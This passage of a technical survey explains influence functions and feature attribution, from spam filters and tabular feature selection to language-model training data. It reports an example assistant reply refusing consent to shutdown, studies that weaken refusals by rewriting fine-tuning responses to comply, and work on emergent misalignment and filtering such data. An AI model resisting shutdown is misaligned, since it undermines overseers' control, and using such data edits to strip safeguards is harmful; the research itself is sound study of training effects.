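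That last step goes beyond what $\phi_{ik}$ estimates. The derivative describes a change to a training row while the validation rows stay the same, but the finished system deletes features from new rows too. If a training email has the wrong label, deleting its most informative words may improve the filter, because the filter would otherwise learn to associate those words with the wrong class. But deleting the same words from a new email could remove the information the filter needs to classify it correctly.

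### From a small change to a deletion

The rule also assumes that the effect of a tiny change in a feature's value continues in a straight line until the value reaches zero. In the three-point regression, this can give the wrong decision. Let the validation set be a single example with input (1, 0) and label 1. The model predicts 2/3, so the validation loss is 1/18. Raising A's first feature lowers this prediction at a rate of 2/9, so its influence on the loss is

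$$\big(\tfrac23-1\big)\cdot\big(-\tfrac29\big) = +\tfrac{2}{27}.$$

The feature has a value of 1, so the rule deletes it, with a predicted drop in loss of 2/27. That would leave a loss of −1/54, which is impossible for a squared error. After retraining, the model predicts 0 and the loss instead rises ninefold, to 1/2. A small reduction in the feature's value would lower the loss, but the rule allows only values of 1 or 0.

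The replacement formula gives the right decision here, but it needs a separate gradient for every feature of every row, whereas a single derivative gives all the entries of $\phi_i$ at once. The replacement formula also has better evidence behind it in convex models. Warnecke and colleagues used it to remove 100 features from a logistic regression that detects malware and to change 100 feature values in a diabetes model. Both updated models had test losses close to those of retrained ones. The update grew less accurate as they changed more features.

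Deleting many features at once is also risky because, if two columns contain the same information, deleting either one may do no harm but deleting both may do a lot. Retraining the selection network with recomputed influences can only partly correct for this, because each influence still describes one small change.

Zero doesn't always mean "absent" in a table, either. In a column of ages scaled to run from 0 to 1, zero is the age of the youngest person in the data.

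### Does the selection help?

Liu and colleagues measured how well the final system predicts, but did not check the estimated effects of single deletions against retraining. Their measure is AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive row above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The table shows averages over ten runs. Lasso and a tree-based method select whole columns, while TabNet, a neural network for tables, selects features for each row as it makes a prediction.

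| Data set | All features | Better of Lasso and trees | TabNet | DIWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 (simulated) | 0.593 | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.690 |
| Syn2 (simulated) | 0.827 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.901 |
| Syn3 (simulated) | 0.700 | 0.724 | 0.782 | 0.785 |
| Coat (shop ratings) | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.669 | 0.674 |
| Adult (income) | 0.891 | 0.897 | 0.907 | 0.923 |
| Bank (marketing) | 0.918 | 0.889 | 0.918 | 0.923 |
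| Credit (card fraud) | 0.886 | 0.946 | 0.931 | 0.950 |

Syn3 is the most relevant of the simulated sets, because its label depends on different features in different rows. The label depends on the first two features if the eleventh is negative, and on the seventh to the tenth otherwise. Selecting features by row clearly helps here, but DIWIFT's lead over TabNet is only 0.003. Its lead is also small on Coat and Bank. On Adult, its lead of 0.016 is about five times the standard deviation between runs. TabNet does better on Syn2.

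In ten rows of Syn3 that Liu and colleagues inspected, the selection network kept most of the features that determined the label and dropped most of the others, but ten rows are too few to estimate an error rate. They also trained the selection network with an ordinary loss instead of influence. This did worse than DIWIFT but better than using all features, so some of the improvement comes from having a selection network at all. DIWIFT was fairly insensitive to how long they had trained the initial model, which is reassuring because networks rarely reach a minimum.

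Liu and colleagues got their most striking result when the training and test data differed. The Coat data contain ratings of coats that shoppers chose for themselves and ratings of coats that researchers assigned to them at random. Liu and colleagues trained on the first kind and tested on the second. DIWIFT did better than using all features, while every competing selection method did worse.

However, the comparison gives DIWIFT an advantage. Half of the random ratings formed the validation set and the other half formed the test set, and DIWIFT chooses features by their effect on the validation loss. It therefore learned directly from data like the test data, while the other methods could use the validation set only to choose their settings. The experiment shows that influence is a workable way to use a small, representative validation set, but showing that it is the best way would require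 training the other methods on the same ratings.

Training can also reduce a model's reliance on a feature without deleting it. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) have a person mark features that the model should ignore, then penalise the model during training for relying on them. The penalty multiplies the input gradient by the influence of each feature on the parameters, with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix. They tested it on images of digits with a grey patch whose shade revealed the label in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network learned the patches and did no better than chance on the test images. With the penalty, the network learned to use the digits, faster than with a penalty on the input gradient alone. Unlike DIWIFT, this method requires the person to know about the patch beforehand.

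### Three meanings of "important"

Saliency, *Pair the Dots* and DIWIFT all give scores that people describe as feature importance, but the scores answer different questions.

A feature's importance to one prediction of a fixed model depends on the input as well as the model. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that a feature with a large coefficient can get almost no attribution when its value in the input is close to zero.

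A feature can also be important to what the model learned, meaning that the model would be different if the feature had been missing from the training data. Meng and colleagues study this kind of importance for single words in single training examples.

Finally, a feature can be important to how well the model performs on new data. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) defines importance this way and distinguishes a feature's value to one particular model from its value to the best possible model. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) describes one way to measure importance, which is to refit the model without the feature and see how much its predictions deteriorate. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) adds that the same attribution formula explains a score when applied to predictions and an error when applied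 to losses, so importance depends on more than the model.

The three can disagree even in the regression with three points. One case is the prediction of 2/3 at (1, 0), with a validation set of two examples that have inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) and are both labelled 2. The last two rows of the table come from deleting a feature from all the training data and refitting the model.

| Measure | First feature | Second feature |
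|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the prediction at (1, 0) | 2/3 | 0 |
| Change in that prediction after refitting without the feature | −2/3 | +5/6 |
| Change in average validation loss after refitting without the feature | −0.06 | +1.01 |

The first feature accounts for the whole prediction, yet the model does better on the validation set without it. The second feature contributes nothing to the prediction, but its presence in the training data changed the prediction more than the first feature's did, because it affected the first feature's weight. It is also the feature that performance on the validation set depends on.

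In the spam filter, too, the word "verify" might account for most of the spam score given to the bank's note and still be worth keeping, because it catches many scams. If mislabelled bank emails gave the word too much weight, correcting their labels would address the error without removing a useful feature.

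## Language models: influential documents, tokens and concepts

A spam filter outputs one label, but a language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To trace such text back to training data, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use the log-probability of a completion as the observable. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", it is

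$$f(\theta) = \log p(c\mid q,\theta) = \sum_{k}\log p(c_k\mid q,\,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1},\,\theta),$$

where $q$ is the prompt and $c_k$ is token $k$ of the completion. The prompt serves only as context, and the probabilities of its own tokens don't count.

The training examples are different too. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, nobody attaches labels. An example $z$ is a passage of $T$ tokens, and each token is the label for the text before it:

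$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1},\theta).$$

The influence formula itself stays the same. With $G$ for the Gauss–Newton matrix and $\lambda$ for the damping, the score of a passage is

$$-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

Since $f$ rises when the completion becomes more likely, helpful passages have positive scores.

### Splitting a passage's score among its tokens

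A passage may run to hundreds of tokens, of which only one sentence matters. The score of a passage splits into a sum over its tokens because a language model applies the same weight matrices at every position. If $a_t$ is a layer's input at position $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the passage's loss with respect to the layer's output there, the gradient for that layer's weights is $\sum_t\delta_t a_t^{\top}$. Let $g_t$ collect the terms for position $t$ from all layers. Then

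$$-\nabla f^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\,-\,s\cdot g_t, \qquad s = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f.$$

The split is exact, and a heatmap of the terms takes little extra computation.

However, a token's term does not measure the effect of deleting the token, because the input $a_t$ also contains information about all the earlier tokens, moved there by the model's attention layers, and the gradient $\delta_t$ contains the errors on all later tokens. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a network that gathers information about a sentence at its punctuation marks. A full stop could then have a high score even if deleting another word would matter more. The heatmaps are also shifted by one place. If a passage is influential because the model learns to predict "George" after "President", the highlighted word is "President".

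A token's score and the effect of its presence on training can have opposite signs. Suppose a model represents each of two tokens by the number 1, multiplies both by the same weight, 0.4, and adds the results to predict a value that should be 1. It predicts 0.8, so the residual is 0.2. If the loss is half the squared residual, training on this passage pushes the weight up with a strength of $0.2\times(1+1) = 0.4$, and each token's score is half of this, or 0.2. If we erase the first token, the prediction falls to 0.4, the residual rises to 0.6, and the push becomes $0.6\times 1 = 0.6$. The first token therefore has a score of +0.2, but its presence weakens the push by 0.2 because it reduces the residual.

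Grosse and colleagues also derived scores that are closer to deleting a token, one for its role as a prediction target and one for its role as context. A target adds one term to the passage's loss, and erasing it removes that term. One can estimate the effect for all tokens at once by moving the parameters a tiny step along $s$, the direction that makes the completion more likely, and measuring how much the probability of each token in the passage rises. A token acts as context through its embedding. Grosse and colleagues found no fully satisfying way to erase that, so they used the effect of scaling the embedding up or down, which is again gradient times value.

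For the completion "hydrogen and oxygen" after "Water is composed of", the most influential passage contained almost the same sentence. The context score was highest on "water" and the prediction score on "hydrogen". Most of their heatmaps still use the simple split. They consider it good enough to find the relevant sentence, but report that they learned little from the sign of a single token's score.

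### The first large models

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence in four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models on which anyone had previously computed influence had 300 million. For most queries, they searched at least ten million passages of 512 tokens each. They compressed the vectors $s$ for many queries and kept them in memory, so that they could reuse each training gradient across queries. They included only the weights of the feed-forward layers, not the attention layers.

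Influence was spread over many passages. An influence score of 1 means that adding one copy of the passage to the training data would raise the completion's log-probability by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. For the eight queries plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1, and scores above 0.1, a rise in probability of about 11%, were rare. When the query was a famous quotation, the top passages contained the exact quotation, so the method can detect memorised text. No such matches were found for ordinary replies by an AI assistant.

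The influential passages also became more abstract as the models grew. In one query, a person asks the assistant to consent to being shut down, and it answers that it would rather keep existing and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with this reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. For each of two queries translated into Korean and Turkish, the ten English passages that most influenced the English version had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, and progressively more in larger ones.

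The most surprising result was that influence depended on word order. Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training sentences saying that the first president of the fictional Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and computed their influence on the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Rewordings that kept the name at the end had high influence. Sentences that began with the name had much less, and deleting everything after the name made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Order also mattered in translation. For an English-to-Mandarin query, one influential passage scored 0.116 with the English text first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

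*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* suggests that the model's lower layers represent words it has already read, while its upper layers prepare the words it is about to predict. Learning to predict "Zorald Pfaff" would therefore change different weights from learning to respond to the name. The paper adds that the result applies to influence functions and may not hold for full training, since the scores describe small changes around the final weights.

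That caution applies to all their findings. They checked the 810-million-parameter model's scores against the proximal Bregman response function, without retraining any model. They also set aside passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because such passages often looked irrelevant. This is a reasonable way to remove errors, but it also makes the published lists look more sensible than the raw rankings. The assistant's replies came from a larger, fine-tuned model, so the scores can help explain why pretraining made a reply likely, but not why the assistant gave it.

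### Influence, content and consequences

People can easily read three claims into a list of influential passages. The first is that each passage is influential, meaning that giving it more weight should make the completion more likely. The second is that it contains the expected property, such as a statement of the fact in question. The third is that changing it and retraining the model would change the model's behaviour.

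The training passages that influence a model's answer are not always the ones that state the relevant fact. A sentence that mentions Paris but not capitals may make "Paris" a more likely answer to "What is the capital of France?" A sentence that states the fact may make no difference, because thousands of others state it too. Grosse and colleagues computed influence and read the passages. Several studies from 2026 went further and either checked the content systematically or retrained models on altered data.

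### Do influential sentences contain the property?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores in a setting where they knew which training sentences had the relevant property. They trained GPT-2-style language models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, they used a filter to find the sentences that had it, then trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether influence scores ranked the removed sentences near the top.

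Four of the properties were points of grammar, each tested with pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The fifth kind was a fact linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland.

The removal clearly affected some points of grammar. With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words like "anymore", which usually need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%. Facts were harder to isolate. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts for which the data offered reasonable support. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact, and those that mentioned just one if that name was not too common. The model trained on the remaining text lacked only 261 of those facts.

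They ranked sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The two test sentences differ only in the property, so the subtraction should cancel the influence of everything else. They compared this ranking with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare words. The table shows how many of the top ten sentences had the property, for the largest model in each setting.

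| Property | Best influence method | Share of top ten | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | K-FAC | 86% | lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | K-FAC | up to 51% | about the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | K-FAC | up to 51% | lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | K-FAC | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general text | TrackStar | 35% | lower |
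| Facts, Wikipedia | TrackStar | 26% | lower |

Gradient similarity did worst throughout. K-FAC was close to TrackStar on facts, which makes it the most consistent of the three.

Keyword search (BM25) gets a perfect score here because the two test sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself". Subtracting one sentence's score from the other's leaves a search for a single word, and nearly every sentence with that word has the property. For facts, the same subtraction hurts BM25. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves a search for "France", whether or not Paris appears. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, BM25 did much better on facts. Influence rankings changed little for three of the five kinds of property, but they needed the subtraction for reflexives and words like "anymore". Outside such experiments,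 a user rarely has a matching incorrect sentence whose score can be subtracted.

More training data didn't make the property much easier to recover. The differences were modest for most of the grammar, and for reflexives precision was clearly higher in models trained on less text. But removing the reflexive sentences had hardly affected those models' accuracy, which rose by 3.6 points with 68 million tokens and fell by 2.7 with 130 million. Each setting had only one training run with the filtered sentences and one without them, and the data order differed between the two. Many of the failures in the run without the sentences may therefore be due to chance, so it is doubtful that the sentences had taught the other model to get those test cases right.

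Many of the other sentences in the top ten shared something with the test case. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but its pronoun has to match "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the texts in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Overlapping with these groups, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which raises the scores of very short texts. In a four-word fragment, the name accounts for much of the gradient's direction.

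A sentence ranked near the top may lack the property because the method made an error, or because sentences without the property also teach it to the model, and checking the sentence's content can't show which.

### Removing influential sentences that lack the property

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by retraining. Language models were already known to learn a point of grammar even when every sentence that displays it has been removed from their training data, so they must be learning it from indirect evidence. The study used influence scores to find that evidence.

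The models had 67 million parameters and trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For 15 points of grammar, the observable was based on the margin $m$, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. A count of correct answers has no useful gradient, so Dai and colleagues averaged the smooth loss

$$-\log\sigma(m)$$

over several hundred pairs. Its gradient gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(-m)$, which is close to zero when the model already strongly prefers the right sentence. The scores therefore concentrate on weak preferences.

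They ranked all the training sentences by relative influence, dropped from the ranking those that directly displayed the point of grammar, and removed the top 60,000 of the rest from the training data, about 2.5% of it. They then trained a new model with the same starting weights and data order, and tested it on pairs they had not used to compute the scores. For comparison, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similarly common words. They did all this for five models that differed only in their starting weights.

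Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every point of grammar in every model. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was specific to the point of grammar for which the sentences were selected, where the median drop was 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points on the others.

This is the strongest evidence so far that influence scores can find sentences on which a language model's behaviour depends, even when those sentences lack the obvious property. However, it applies to groups of 60,000 sentences and is weak evidence about any single one. The size of the losses is also hard to interpret, because they were generally largest where the models had learned least, including a type of question on which they chose the right sentence only 31% of the time. A model that does worse than guessing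 has not learned the rule, so a further fall may reflect a change in the probabilities it gives certain words. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since templates with a small vocabulary produced all the test sentences. The loss on sentences with "only" is harder to dismiss, because the models scored 82% on them and lost 42 points more than after random removal.

The result that direct evidence mattered less is weaker. For the five points of grammar with enough examples, removing 60,000 sentences that showed the point directly did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. But Dai and colleagues chose the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones for their influence. Removing the most influential direct sentences would be a fairer comparison.

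They also measured what the influential sentences contained. Sentences that displayed the point of grammar were more common in the top 60,000 than in the data as a whole, but made up at most 34% of that group, with a median of 5.7%. The indirect sentences often had part of the required structure. For example, one test pair used the sentence "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", in which "themselves" must match "patients" and not "couch". One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the reflexive and its subject but no clause in between. For the 11 points of grammar where they could measure this, the indirect sentences met the structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones. Shared vocabulary explained much less, as the indirect sentences' keyword scores were only 1.15 to 1.33 times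 as high. This supports Sindlinger and colleagues' impression that partial matches are relevant, and adds the comparison with random sentences that it lacked.

### Changing what an influential example teaches

Fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from pairs of instructions and responses, allows a third kind of test. For example, Luo and colleagues changed how often models decline unanswerable questions by rewriting the responses in influential examples. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight did not work reliably.

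Their observable was the average log-probability of a refusal over 300 such questions, for example how long it will be before AI takes over the world. One helpful training example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a refusal as the response. In a harmful example, the user asked whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response was a comparison anyway. By the influence formula, giving helpful examples more weight should make refusals more common, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent effect at any weight they tried.

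Rewriting a training example changes its gradient. When Luo and colleagues replaced the original responses with refusals and recomputed the influence scores, the harmful examples became helpful. For each example, the difference between the new score and the old one is the replacement estimate that Koh and Liang derived for edited inputs. This difference estimates the effect of the rewriting, which the original score does not.

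Luo and colleagues also selected examples without influence scores, choosing those that most strongly activated a direction in the model's internal state associated with unanswerable questions. Rewriting these examples to encourage answers worked about as well as rewriting the influential ones. Rewriting them as refusals had little effect, probably because many of their responses were already refusals.

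They repeated the experiment for refusals of harmful requests, using one 7-billion-parameter model. Higher scores are better on all three benchmarks in the table. The first two contain harmful requests, and a low score on XSTest can mean that the model refuses harmless ones.

| Change to the training data | Examples chosen | WJB-Harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
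| Responses rewritten as refusals | Helpful | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Responses rewritten to comply | Helpful | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |
| Weight doubled | Helpful | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Deleted | Helpful | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |

Doubling or deleting examples again had little effect, and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. When the aim was to strengthen refusals, the choice of examples mattered, since rewriting random ones had almost no effect. Rewriting influential ones also led to a much lower score on XSTest, which Luo and colleagues attribute to refusals of harmless requests. When the aim was to weaken refusals, rewriting random examples did nearly as much damage on WJB-Harmful as rewriting influential ones, and about half as much on HarmBench. Much of that effect therefore comes from the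 new responses, regardless of which examples receive them.

Together with the grammar study, this shows that an intervention's success depends on more than the influence ranking. Deleting 2.5% of the data, selected by influence, had a large effect in one study and almost none in the other. The studies differ in model size, training stage and behaviour, so it's hard to say why. One possibility is that the pretrained model could already refuse before fine-tuning, whereas Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so those models could learn grammar only from the remaining sentences.

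### A concept inside the model as the observable

All these observables depend on the probability of particular words. If a model gives a cruel reply that also mentions identity checks and privacy laws, some training examples will score highly because they make the legal terms more likely. *Concept Influence* (February 2026) introduces a method that measures influence on the cruelty instead.

Let $a(x,\theta)$ be the model's internal state at some layer when it reads the text $x$, and let $v$ be a direction in that space that stands for a concept. A researcher can get $v$ from a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on internal states, or from a latent of a sparse autoencoder. The observable is how strongly the text activates the concept, $v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}},\theta)$, and the effect of extra weight on training example $z$ is

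$$-\,\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}},\theta)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

The published formula leaves out the minus sign.

The paper compares ordinary influence functions to saliency maps, which mark where the important parts of an input are but not what they represent. Its method takes a named feature in the model, such as "evil", and ranks whole training examples by their effect on that feature. Training-feature attribution instead marks words or pixels in the training example. The two are compatible because only the vector $s$ changes, so one could split a concept score among the tokens of a training passage as Grosse and colleagues split their influence scores. MOSAIC also uses internal features, but it uses them to divide up the training example's score, whereas this method explains the feature itself.

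The method requires someone to choose the concept beforehand, so it is less suited to discovering causes that nobody suspected. A training example could also raise the activation of a direction without changing what the model writes, if later layers make little use of it. These scores therefore need to be checked by retraining, as other scores do.

The researchers tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four data sets: objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Half of the examples in each set were harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those ranked highest or lowest, and fine-tuned again. Another language model then rated how evil the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

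Concept Influence separated the data better than ordinary influence functions on all four sets. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a model rated more evil than one trained on everything. With insecure code, training on the full set gave an evil score of about 1, and training on the selected examples gave a score roughly ten times higher. The two methods' influence scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the sets, so changing the observable changed the ranking substantially. Part of the advantage may come from the choice of test, because the concept direction and the rating were about the same trait.

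They also derived two approximations that need no Hessian. Setting $H$ to the identity matrix, and then treating the product of the two examples' derivatives as an identity matrix too, leaves the alignment between $v$ and the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state. Projection Difference replaces that gradient with a difference between two internal states:

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big],$$

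where $y$ is the training response and $y'$ is the response the model would have given by itself. A large value means that the example shows more of the concept than the model already does. Vector Filter drops $y'$ and keeps only $v\cdot a(x,y)$, which saves the time needed to generate the model's own response.

The paper calls these first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but the derivation is not rigorous. Replacing the product of derivatives with an identity matrix removes the test input from the formula. Vector Filter therefore measures whether a training example contains the concept and no longer estimates the effect of training on it.

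| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

The times for the first two methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian. The faster methods worked well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On faulty mathematics, Vector Filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples. Wrong sums don't express the concept of evil, even if training on them makes a model worse, so a method that looks only for that concept will miss them.

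On real data, the simplest method, Vector Filter, performed best. Fine-tuning a model on a full set of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of which were toxic, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Checking the content should be enough in cases like this, because toxic conversations visibly contain what the filter detects. The differences in evil score are also small on a scale that runs to 100.
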